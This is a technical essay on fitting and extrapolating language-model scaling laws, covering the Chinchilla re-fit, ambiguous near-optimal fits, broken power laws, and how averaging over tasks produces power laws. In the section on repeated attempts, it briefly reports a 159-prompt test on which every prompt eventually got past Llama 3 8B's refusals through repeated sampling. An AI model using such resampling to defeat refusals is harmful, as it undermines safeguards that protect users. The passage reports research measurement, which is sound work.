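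This may have happened in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which reports scaling laws for networks that learn to reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a small number of active features. A large enough network of this kind can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the researchers expected no floor, but the fit was substantially worse without one. They tentatively suggest that the activity mixes components with different amounts of structure, and that reconstruction of the less structured ones improves more slowly. When they trained on random noise, the exponent was only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activity of similar dimension from GPT-2 small. The loss from a component with an exponent of 0.04 falls by only about a quarter over a thousandfold increase in scale, so it is easy to mistake for a constant when fitting.

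Including a floor, E, improved the fit even for these networks, which there was good reason to think had none, just as it does for text, where there is good reason to expect some floor. An improved fit with E is therefore evidence that the curve flattens over the range of the runs, but much weaker evidence about the loss it would eventually reach.

### The Chinchilla re-fit

The Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, has five constants, whose best values must be found by search. Any choice of the five gives a predicted loss for each run, which can be compared with the measured loss. Hoffmann and colleagues took the difference between the logarithms of the two losses and scored it with the Huber loss, which squares very small errors but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few bad runs cannot dominate. The fitting error is the average score over all runs.

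The search starts from a grid of 4,500 combinations of starting values. From each one, an optimizer called L-BFGS adjusts the constants to lower the fitting error until it finds no further improvement nearby. The procedure keeps the best result. Many later studies have used the same method, usually called Approach 3 because it was the third of three in the Chinchilla paper.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to reproduce the result in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published graph by reading each point's position and converting its colour into a loss, accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five runs that had unusually high losses and very little training text for the size of the model, then fitted the same formula to the other 240.

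| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Re-fit | Standard error of the re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The floor and the data exponent each rose by about four standard errors. B rose fivefold, but its standard error is so large that Besiroglu and colleagues did not count the change as statistically significant. Barkeshli and colleagues later fitted the formula to the same recovered data and got almost identical values, including a floor of 1.817.

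Most of the visible misfit came from rounding. The Chinchilla paper printed β as 0.28, while a comment in its source files gave 0.2849. For a data set of 10^11 tokens, the rounding alone makes the data term 13% too large. Even with the more precise values, the original constants fitted clearly worse than the new ones. According to one of the paper's lead authors, the team had averaged the scores over the runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the optimizer's stopping rule ended the search before it reached the minimum.

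The same mistake made the result look far more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data to see how much the constants varied, but each repeat also stopped early, close to where it began. They reported that the exponent for the best model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. The re-fit's interval is about fifty times as wide, and getting an interval as narrow as the original would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

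The two fits lead to very different training plans. The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the 20 that the team used for Chinchilla itself. The re-fit implies about 20, which agrees with the paper's other two methods and supports the usual rule of thumb. But the uncertainty grows with scale, and for runs of 10^26 FLOPs or more, the re-fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

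The estimated floor affects forecasts. At 20 tokens per parameter and a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, the original constants predict a loss of about 1.77. The re-fit implies that no model can get below 1.82, even though it uses the same formula and largely the same runs.

Much of this was a correctable error, but the effect of the five discarded runs is harder to dismiss. Restoring them raises E by 0.07, to 1.89, and β to 0.45, and gives B a value of 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650. Since those runs are only 2% of the data, the data do not determine E very firmly.

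### Near-optimal fits

Even an optimizer that runs to completion doesn't show how much better the best possible fit would be than the one it found. It also returns only one set of constants, when others might fit almost as well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), by Mlodozeniec of the University of Cambridge and Frei of Google DeepMind, studies both problems. They call the second a Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for cases where very different models explain the same data about equally well.

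They supply the missing guarantee with a method called branch and bound. It divides the space of possible constants into boxes, each covering a range of values for every constant, and calculates the smallest fitting error that any choice inside a box could have. If that error is larger than the error of a fit already found, the method discards the whole box. It then splits the remaining boxes into smaller ones and repeats.

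This works only if the bound for a box is quick to calculate. Mlodozeniec and Frei rewrite each term A x^(−α) as C r^s, where C is the size of the term at the smallest x in the data, r = e^(−α), and s is the logarithm of x divided by that smallest x. Raising E, C or r then never lowers a run's predicted loss, so the lowest prediction in a box comes from setting every constant to its lower limit, and the highest from setting every constant to its upper limit.

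One box in the worked example has E between 1.0 and 1.1, A between 1.2 and 1.3, and α between 0.3 and 0.4. At x = 1,000, the lowest prediction in the box is 1.08 and the highest is 1.26. The measured loss there is 2.16, so these two calculations show that every one of the infinitely many fits in the box misses by at least 0.90. Adding up these minimum errors over all runs gives the bound.

The search stops when no remaining box could beat the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. A variant finds the highest and lowest losses that any near-optimal fit predicts at a larger scale. The guarantees hold within the range of constants the user chose to search.

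To show how wide that range of predictions can be, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten artificial runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs with 2% noise and fitted the three-constant law L = E + A C^(−α), where C is compute. Two of the fits had errors within 0.12% of each other, and both were within 1% of the lowest possible error. At 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, 300 times the largest run, these two fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they implied for the same loss. Across all fits within 1% of the lowest possible error, the predicted loss at 3 × 10^23 FLOPs ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

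They designed this example to be ambiguous, so the 74.6 shows what can happen and does not estimate how often it does. For that they turned to four real ladders:

| Ladder | Runs in the fit | Largest compute in the fit (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's runs on the DCLM text collection | 149 | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Delphi, from the open Marin project | 81 | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla, recovered from graphs | 123 | 3 × 10^21 |
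| Llama 3, recovered from graphs | 133 | 1 × 10^22 |

For each ladder, they fitted the five-constant formula with the usual procedure, using 3,125 starting points. They then looked for the constants that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest compute, with 20 tokens per parameter, while still fitting at least as well. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between these extreme fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

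These figures combine both problems. The usual procedure missed the best fit on all four ladders, with a fitting error 2% to 180% above the minimum. The comparison includes every fit that matches the usual procedure's error, so a better optimizer would rule some of them out. Starting from a denser grid generally narrowed the range, but not reliably. On the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

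The range could also be wider than Mlodozeniec and Frei found, because they used a local search that may have missed more extreme values. They did not have enough compute to certify the full range for five constants at such tight tolerances. The real ladders therefore show that a fit as good as the usual one can imply a very different forecast, but not how much disagreement would remain among fits within 1% of the best.

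Part of the ambiguity comes from how researchers choose their runs. Many ladders train every model at the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. If α and β are equal and D = 20N, the two falling terms merge into one:

A N^(−α) + B (20N)^(−α) = (A + B × 20^(−α)) N^(−α)

The runs then determine only the sum in brackets. With α = 0.3, the pairs A = 400, B = 400 and A = 200, B = 891 give identical losses for every run on the ladder. At 200 tokens per parameter, the second pair predicts a loss above the floor that is 21% lower than the first pair predicts. In practice the exponents are close but not equal, so the constants are very hard but not impossible to separate.

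Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that this sensitivity grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. They trained about 1,900 models with at most 77 million parameters each. In their controlled comparisons, ladders with scattered ratios of tokens to parameters predicted held-out models better 97.3% of the time than ladders limited to a few fixed ratios. That percentage may not carry over to large models, since all of theirs were small.

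Of the 24 published designs that Kricheli and colleagues could check, 13 had too little variety in their ratios to separate A from B well. They note that most of the 13 fell short of the threshold by less than a factor of four, which leaves the split between model size and data uncertain but does not make the fit useless. The Chinchilla design easily meets the threshold, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Runs from that study still gave a wide range of forecasts under the usual procedure, so varied ratios help but do not fully determine the extrapolation.

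Every fit compared so far is a power law with a floor, so even someone who fully accepts that form still has to justify which curve they extrapolate. A range taken over near-optimal fits also assumes that the true curve has this form. That assumption was false in the artificial example, where Mlodozeniec and Frei generated the runs from two power laws joined end to end, with an exponent of 0.47 at small scales, 0.33 at large ones, and no floor. The fits could represent the change in slope only as an approach to a floor. At 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, the lowest loss predicted by any near-optimal fit was 0.120, while the generating formula gives about 0.045.

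## Curves that look straight over a limited range

Many curves besides a power law with a floor bend slowly enough to look straight on log-log axes. Whether the bend is visible in a ladder of runs depends on the range of compute it covers, the number of runs and how noisy they are.

### How much of a bend a ladder can show

Write u for log₁₀ x, so that one unit of u is a decade, or a factor of ten. With u measured from any chosen point, a smooth log-log curve near that point satisfies

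log₁₀ y ≈ constant − su − cu²

where s is the local slope at the point and the slope changes by 2c per decade. Over a short enough interval the u² term is too small to see. If runs cover W decades densely, the best straight line misses the curve by cW²/6 at the ends and by half that in the middle. Halving the range cuts both misses to a quarter. This holds for practically any smooth curve, so a straight plot over one or two decades says very little about the formula behind it.

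The same algebra shows how much data it takes to detect a bend. If n runs spread evenly over W decades and each has independent noise of size σ in log₁₀ y, the standard error of c is about

13.4σ / (W²√n)

The range matters far more than the number of runs, since doubling W helps detect a bend as much as doing sixteen times as many runs. With a bend of c = 0.01 and noise of 5%, it takes about 40 runs over three decades to put the bend two standard errors from zero, while six runs over six decades put it four standard errors away. Noise of 5% is plausible for excess loss, the part of the loss above the floor, because when the excess is a fifth of the total, a 1% error in the loss is a 5% error in the excess.

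A pure power law can visibly fail to fit when the range of compute is very wide. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, read the points off a graph in OpenAI's GPT-4 report that covers runs spanning about ten orders of magnitude of compute. A straight line gave an R² of 0.96, and a power law with a floor gave 0.9999. Few published sets of training runs span nearly as wide a range.

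### Six curves through the same four runs

Suppose the true excess loss is

log₁₀ y = −0.15u − 0.01u²

with u = log₁₀ of compute in some convenient unit. This log-quadratic curve is the counterpart of the log-normal distribution, whose density is also a parabola on log-log axes. Its local slope is 0.15 + 0.02u. A researcher trains four models, at u = 0, 1, 2 and 3, measures them without noise and fits a line:

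log₁₀ y = 0.01 − 0.18u

The line has an R² of about 0.998 and is off by about 2% at each run. At u = 6, which is 1,000 times the compute of the last run, the true excess loss is 0.055 and the line predicts 0.085, which is 55% too high. The line reaches 0.055 only at u = 7.06, so it overstates the compute needed for that loss by a factor of about 11.

With a floor of 1.7 and an excess loss of 1.3y, as in the earlier worked example, the predicted total loss at u = 6 is 1.81 and the true loss is 1.77. The elevenfold error in compute corresponds to only a 2% error in loss.

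Other formulas fit these four runs about as well. All the curves in this table, including the fitted line, stay within about 3% of one another at the four observed scales.

| Curve | Formula for y | Local slope | y at x = 10 | y at x = 100 | y at x = 1,000 | y at x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (the fitted line) | 1.023 x^(−0.18) | 0.18 | 0.676 | 0.447 | 0.295 | 0.085 |
| Log-quadratic | 10^(−0.15u − 0.01u²) | 0.15 + 0.02u | 0.692 | 0.457 | 0.288 | 0.055 |
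| Stretched exponential | exp(3 − 3x^0.05) | 0.15 x^0.05 | 0.693 | 0.460 | 0.290 | 0.050 |
| Power law with a cutoff | x^(−0.17) e^(−x/14,500) | 0.17 + x/14,500 | 0.676 | 0.454 | 0.288 | about 10^(−31) |
| Logistic in log x | 1/(0.32 + 0.68 x^0.22) | 0.22(1 − 0.32y) | 0.690 | 0.456 | 0.292 | 0.069 |
| Broken power law | x^(−0.16), falling as x^(−0.20) beyond x = 32 | 0.16, then 0.20 | 0.692 | 0.457 | 0.288 | 0.072 |

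A stretched exponential has the form A exp(−(x/x₀)^β), with β between 0 and 1. Its local slope on a log-log plot has magnitude β(x/x₀)^β, which grows by a factor of 10^β per decade of x. An ordinary exponential has β = 1, so its slope grows tenfold per decade, which makes it easy to rule out. At β = 0.05, the slope grows by only 12% per decade.

A cutoff bends the curve almost entirely at the right-hand edge of the range. The term x/14,500 adds 0.0007 to the slope at x = 10 and 0.07 at x = 1,000, so the bend noticeably affects only the largest run. By x = 1,000,000, the excess loss is almost zero.

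The logistic curve levels off at small x, where y approaches a ceiling of 1/0.32, or about 3.1, and becomes a power law with exponent 0.22 at large x. Real losses must similarly level off at small x, since a model that has learned nothing has a high but finite loss.

The broken power law agrees exactly with the log-quadratic at all four runs, so measuring those runs more precisely could not distinguish the two. A much larger run would distinguish them, but a run between the existing ones would barely help, because the curves differ by less than 2% even at the break.

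A straight line is too pessimistic about all five bent curves, which steepen, and too optimistic about a power law with a floor, which flattens. A researcher who does not know the floor may subtract too little, and the flattening this causes can cancel the steepening. For example, if the true loss is 1.7 + 1.3y with the log-quadratic y, subtracting 1.44 instead of 1.7 leaves four points that lie on a straight line to within 0.3%. The resulting law predicts a loss equal to the true floor, 1.70, at u = 6.

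### Two straight lines for the best model size

The best-documented real case is the disagreement over how fast the optimal model size grows with compute (C). It grows as C^0.73 in Kaplan's fit and as about C^0.50 in the Chinchilla study.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the gap to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A transformer of width d and depth l has about 12ld² parameters in its layers. If the depth grows in proportion to the width, that number grows as d³. The embedding table holds d numbers for each entry in the vocabulary, so it grows only as d, which is the cube root of the rest. With N for all parameters and P for the parameters without embeddings, this gives

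N = P + ωP^(1/3)

Kaplan and colleagues plotted the best model size for a given amount of compute in non-embedding parameters (P), while Hoffmann and colleagues, in the Chinchilla study, plotted it in total parameters (N). Pearce and Song related the two counts by N = P + ωP^(1/3) and estimated ω ≈ 47,491 from the Chinchilla model sizes. This relation is curved on log-log axes, so the best size cannot follow an exact power law on both plots.

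Pearce and Song put the relation into the Chinchilla formula and worked out the local slope g of the best P against compute, with the embeddings left out of both:

1/g = 1 − (1/β) × (P^(2/3) + ω/9)/(P^(2/3) + ω/3) + ((1 + α)/β) × (P^(2/3) + ω/3)/(P^(2/3) + ω)

With the constants from the Chinchilla re-fit, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, the formula gives these values across the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues trained:

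| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings as a share of all parameters | Local slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.5% | 0.53 |

For still larger models the slope levels off at 0.51. So the Chinchilla law implies a curve whose slope nearly halves between a million and 1.5 billion parameters. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted one power law to the best model at each level of compute. They got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

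The simulation assumes that the Chinchilla law holds at sizes far below those in the Chinchilla study, so on its own it shows only that the two results are compatible. Pearce and Song also trained five small models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters each, including embeddings. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

They account in a similar way for the two teams' different exponents for loss, 0.057 in Kaplan's pure power law and 0.155 to 0.178 above the Chinchilla floor. Simulated Chinchilla losses, plotted against compute without embeddings and fitted without a floor, gave exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. Over that range, the pure power law fitted the simulated losses better than a power law with a floor, although the formula that generated them includes a floor. The curve is nearly straight because two bends offset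 each other. The floor flattens the large end, and leaving out embedding compute flattens the small end by moving the small runs further to the left than the large ones.

### What experiments add to the explanation

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated the same puzzle by reproducing Kaplan's set-up and changing one thing at a time until they reached the Chinchilla result. They did over 900 training runs, using models with 5 to 901 million parameters and budgets of up to about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. The last column extends each line to the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla, about 23,000 times the largest budget in the fit.

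| Set-up | Exponent for best model size | R² | Predicted best size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.999 | about 3 trillion |
| Also counting the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 | 787 billion |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 | 292 billion |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each budget | 0.571 | 0.998 | 183 billion |
| Tuned optimizer settings, constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.997 | 77 billion |

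Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This understates the total by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. They also used the same long warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens in this reproduction. Warmup is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Small models had to train on more text than was optimal to finish warmup, so the results at small budgets seemed to favour small models and long training. The batch size, the amount of text per update, was also too large for small models, which received only a few hundred updates.

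Each of these faults affects small models more than large ones, which changes the slope of the line without bending it much. Porian and colleagues got an R² above 0.99 at every stage, and the highest value came with the exponent furthest from the corrected one. The predicted model sizes at Chinchilla's compute differ by a factor of about 40. The R² values are no reason to prefer 0.50, so the reasons have to come from the recipe, such as a correct count of operations and proper tuning at each size.

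Pearce and Song attribute almost the whole gap to how parameters are counted. In Porian and colleagues' sequence, counting the last layer accounts for 0.13 of a total fall of 0.34 in the exponent, and the warmup and optimizer settings account for most of the rest. Some of this difference probably comes from the ranges of model sizes, since Pearce and Song simulated models with as few as 790 parameters besides embeddings, where the embeddings are nearly all of the parameters. The starting points also differ, because Kaplan's uncorrected exponent was 0.88 and the familiar 0.73 already includes an adjustment for batch size. Neither explanation relies on learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested as the cause. Changing the decay moved the exponent by only 0.03 in both sets of experiments.

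Even with the counting settled, a small change in the formula can greatly change the recommended model size. *Skaling* (2026) keeps the two falling terms of the Chinchilla formula but raises their sum to a fitted power k. The original formula only adds the terms, so more text benefits a small model as much as a large one. When k differs from 1, the benefit depends on the model's size, as it did in Kaplan's two-variable formula. The algebra for the best ratio of tokens to parameters is unchanged, but the fitted constants are different, so the recommended ratios diverge as compute grows and differ by a factor of 100 at frontier compute.

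### Broken power laws

If one exponent does not describe a whole ladder, an obvious remedy is to allow several. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed a formula that astrophysicists use for this purpose:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × Π (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

The product Π runs over n breaks. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve and c₀ is the exponent of the first segment. Each break has three constants of its own: its position dᵢ, the change in slope cᵢ and its width fᵢ. With no breaks, the formula is a power law with a floor. The local slope of y − a is

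c₀ + Σ cᵢzᵢ/(1 + zᵢ), where zᵢ = (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)

The fraction zᵢ/(1 + zᵢ) is close to 0 well below dᵢ and close to 1 well above it, so the slope changes by cᵢ across the break. The middle 80% of that change, from 10% to 90%, takes about 1.9fᵢ decades. A break with fᵢ = 0.1 is a visible corner, but one with fᵢ = 2 spreads over nearly four decades, and most ladders would contain only part of it.

The formula can also describe curves that a simple power law cannot, such as double descent, where a model's error rises for a while as scale increases and then falls again.

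Ferbach and colleagues ended up with two exponents while studying something else. They were comparing optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, on a ladder of models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For AdamW, the standard optimizer, and with embeddings included in the compute, a single power law gave

L = 1.045 + 2.16 C^(−0.074)

with an R² of 0.997. Adding another power term gave

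L = 0.106 + 0.405 C^(−0.211) + 2.68 C^(−0.030)

with an R² above 0.9999. C is in petaflop-hours, each worth 3.6 × 10^18 FLOPs. A sum of two falling power laws always flattens on log-log axes, because the term with the smaller exponent gradually takes over, and the same thing happens when losses on different tasks add up. Ferbach and colleagues interpret the two terms as a steep early regime and a slow later one.

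Adding the second term lowered the fitted floor from about 1.05 to 0.11. Yet at a thousand times the largest compute in the ladder, the formula with the lower floor predicts a higher loss, about 2.00 compared with 1.92, because its second term falls slowly. The exponent of the single law is also uncertain. It dropped from 0.074 to 0.048 when Ferbach and colleagues constrained the floor to near zero.

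The evidence for two regimes also depends on whether compute includes the embeddings. When Ferbach and colleagues left them out, as Kaplan did, the single power law with a floor fit the same runs with an R² of 0.9998, and adding the second term did not improve the fit. Embeddings take up a larger share of the compute in small models, so including them steepens the curve at the small end. This must account for at least some of the steep early regime, so it would be rash to treat the two exponents as two stages of learning.

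### Can enough segments fit anything?

Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a broken power law with enough segments can fit any smooth function of one variable. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the breaks are real. A curve with one break already has six constants, twice as many as a power law with a floor.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* defends its formula, the broken power law, by arguing that an over-flexible curve should predict new runs badly. The paper fits each candidate formula to the smaller runs and measures its error on the larger ones. The broken power law had the lowest error on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. No other formula was best on more than 14% and 10%, and a power law with a floor was best on only 4% and 5%. On one bird-recognition task, the typical error was about 2% for the broken power law and 9% for the power law with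 a floor. The paper also reports that a small number of breaks is usually enough.

These results are good evidence that many performance curves bend, and that a bent curve predicts the next stretch of data better than a straight line. They are less informative about the loss of language models, because most of the image results concern error rates on specific tasks, and there is more reason to expect bends in those than in a loss. The extrapolations are also short by the standards of AI forecasting. Caballero and colleagues single out one that reaches more than ten times beyond the fitted data.

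*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to several inputs at once, such as model size, data and training steps. The extended formula had the lowest extrapolation error on 61% of the image tasks and 89% of the language tasks. On the original Chinchilla runs, its typical error on held-out losses was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the Chinchilla formula.

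Their most useful comparison is with three stripped-down versions of their own formula. With enough breaks, all four versions can approximate any continuous positive function, so none is more flexible in principle. The full version differs in the constraints it builds in. For example, when only one input is holding a model back, the limit on performance must depend on that input alone. The stripped-down versions won at most 22% of the image tasks and 11% of the language tasks. If flexibility alone explained the full version's success, all four should have done about equally well. The advantage seems to come from the constraints, which are testable claims about how training works.

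Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, got a much less favourable result for broken power laws. They refitted several formulas to five published sets of language-model runs, holding out roughly the 10% of runs in each set that used the most compute. A broken power law with two breaks predicted the held-out losses worse than the plain Chinchilla formula on all five sets, though the difference was tiny on one. On the Chinchilla runs, its typical error was 6.7%, compared with 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula. When they instead held out the runs trained on the most text, the broken power law did worse on three of the five sets.

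The test was hard for the formula with breaks, because Bryant and Liu combined model size, data and compute into a single variable before fitting it. They describe this as standard practice, but it discards the distinction between a model that is too small and one that has seen too little text. They did not test the multi-input version, which keeps that distinction. Their results still show that adding breaks does not reliably improve a forecast. The formula they propose is a logistic curve without breaks, of the kind in the table of six. It runs between a floor and the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens, and its error on the held-out Chinchilla runs was 0.8%.

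Barkeshli and colleagues train a small neural network to predict the loss from model size and data, instead of using a fixed two-variable formula. The network has clearly lower errors than the Chinchilla formula, including on validation runs. They use it to fill the gaps between their runs, where its flexibility does little harm. To describe how the best loss changes with compute, they still use a power law with a floor.

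No formula can locate a break that lies far beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues (2026) examined this with a task on which a small network shows no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps and then improves. They simulated the task's fitted curve without noise, as if they had averaged over infinitely many runs. Even then, the formula predicted what happened after a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to that break.

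## How averaging over tasks changes the shape of a curve

Most quantities on scaling plots, including loss and benchmark scores, are averages. An average can follow a power law even when none of its parts does, so a straight log-log plot of the average is weak evidence of how the parts behave. The range over which the line stays straight also depends on what is averaged.

### How exponentials average to a power law

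Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that the problem remains unsolved after k attempts is

(1 − p)^k

This is exponential decay. With p = 0.5, the chance is about 0.001 after 10 attempts. With p = 0.01, it is about 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00004 after 1,000. On log-log axes, every such curve bends steadily downwards.

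Now take a large collection of problems in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share that remains unsolved is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

For large k this is practically 1/k, a power law with an exponent of 1.

The average falls more slowly than an exponential because the easy problems are solved first. After k attempts at every problem, those still unsolved are mostly hard, and the next attempt solves only 1/(k + 2) of the unsolved problems. With an exponential, that fraction would stay the same. After 100 attempts, about 99% of the unsolved problems are among the hardest 5% of all the problems.

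Other spreads give other exponents. A common choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). The average share unsolved is then

Γ(a + b) Γ(b + k) / (Γ(b) Γ(a + b + k)) ≈ (Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)) k^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The approximation holds for large k. The exponent is a, and b affects only the height of the curve.

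The share of problems with a success probability below some small ε is proportional to ε^a, so a small exponent a means that very hard problems are common. Making ε ten times smaller leaves a tenth as many problems below it if a = 1, but about half as many if a = 0.3.

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to loss, as a heuristic for how loss falls with a network's depth. Each feature's contribution to the loss decays exponentially as layers are added, with its own characteristic depth τ. If the loss-weighted distribution of these depths falls as τ^(−β), the total loss falls as depth^(−(β − 1)). Theories in which skills occur with unequal frequencies rely on a similar sum.

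### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

The clearest example in AI comes from letting a model try the same problem many times. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics questions, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt reached the right answer. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of them with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The average success rate within k attempts, called pass@k, roughly followed

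−log(pass@k) ≈ a k^(−b)

Once most problems are solved, the left side is close to the share that remains unsolved. The horizontal axis is the number of attempts, which is a form of inference compute, not training compute. The model stays the same along the whole curve, so b is not comparable to the exponents in the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this pattern conflicted with the exponential decay expected for any single problem. When they plotted the 128 problems separately for the Pythia models, each problem's curve fell exponentially, even though the average followed a power law.

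This check is weaker than it sounds, because the standard formula computes a problem's whole curve from one number, its count of successes in 10,000 attempts, and almost any count gives something close to an exponential. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that a problem's estimated success rate at one value of k determines its estimate at every other. The points on these plots are therefore far from independent, and the informative evidence is how success rates differ between problems.

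Schaeffer and colleagues found that those rates had a long tail of very low values. They also proved that the aggregate power law requires such a tail. For large k, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success probabilities near zero behaves like p^(b−1), and under mild conditions only if it does. When they used all the data, exponents calculated from the fitted distribution agreed closely with those from the aggregate plot. The aggregate exponents rose from 0.194 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to 0.370 for the 12-billion-parameter one. Making ten times as many attempts therefore multiplies −log(pass@k) by 0.64 for the smallest model and 0.43 for the largest.

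The proof concerns the limit of many attempts, and much of the data falls short of that limit. In the fitted law for the largest model, success rises from about 2% with one attempt to 87% with 10,000. Even 10,000 attempts can't reliably distinguish a problem the model has a one in 100,000 chance of solving from one it can never solve, so the data are sparsest in the part of the tail that matters most for extrapolation.

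Not every curve was straight. Brown and colleagues got their poorest fit on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of 130 problems that the models had to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Schaeffer and colleagues explain a different exception, from a test with 159 prompts that chat models are meant to refuse. On that test, the aggregate curve for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every prompt got past the model's refusals within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts to keep the curve straight. Schaeffer and colleagues did their problem-by-problem analysis on MATH, not the Lean proofs, so it doesn't settle why the fit on MiniF2F-MATH was poor.

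Because the hardest tasks determine the exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed estimating it from the distribution of success rates instead of by fitting a line to the log-log plot. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method reduced the relative error about tenfold. Fitting a line would have needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much inference compute to reach the same accuracy.

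That saving does not transfer directly to real problems. Kazdan and colleagues, an overlapping team, found that the method's way of binning success rates exaggerated the number of very hard problems. On real data, the method consistently underestimated success after many attempts. Their replacement fits a Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures, and devotes more of the attempts to the hardest problems. Its forecasts came closest to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem.

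A straight-line fit did particularly badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. In the version Kazdan and colleagues describe, the success rate itself is a power of k, which has no upper limit. Brown's formula cannot exceed 100%, so these impossible forecasts are weaker evidence against it.

### The same argument in psychology

Psychologists had argued about this effect long before. According to the power law of practice, the time a person needs for a task falls as a power of the number of practice trials. Much of the evidence came from averages over many people, and each person's time might have fallen exponentially at a different rate.

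Richard Anderson and Ryan Tweney raised this kind of objection about memory in *Artifactual power curves in forgetting* (1997). They argued that averaging exponential forgetting curves with different rates could produce a power law that fit no individual in the group. John Wixted and Ebbe Ebbesen replied in *Genuine power curves in forgetting* the same year that individual people's curves were also closer to a power law than to an exponential.

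Individual data on practice gave the opposite result. In *The power law repealed* (2000), Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted power and exponential curves to 7,910 learning series from 475 people. The exponential fitted better in every data set that had not been averaged, and averaging biased the comparison towards the power law. The averaging argument was sound in both disputes, but testing whether it explained the result required individual curves.

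Averaging does not always produce a power law. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems learn from real-world environments, tracks scores over time on many tasks. The curves for single tasks are often jagged, but as more tasks are averaged, the curve becomes smoother and closer to a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time. The paper's explanation is that each task follows its own S-curve, and that the midpoints and speeds of these curves are similar enough for the average to keep that shape. A wide spread of rates favours a power law instead.

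### Sums of power laws

If every part does follow a power law, the total generally does not. Write the total as

y = a₁ x^(−α₁) + a₂ x^(−α₂) + …

with positive constants aᵢ. Let wᵢ be the share of y that comes from part i at a given x. The local slope of the total is the weighted average of the exponents:

s = w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + …

As x grows, s drifts towards the smallest exponent, as in the two-term law of Ferbach and colleagues. The rate of this drift has a simple form:

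ds/d(ln x) = −(variance of the exponents, weighted by wᵢ)

A variance is never negative, so the curve is convex on log-log axes, meaning it can only become flatter. It is straight only if all the exponents are equal. The power law with a floor is a special case in which one part has an exponent of zero.

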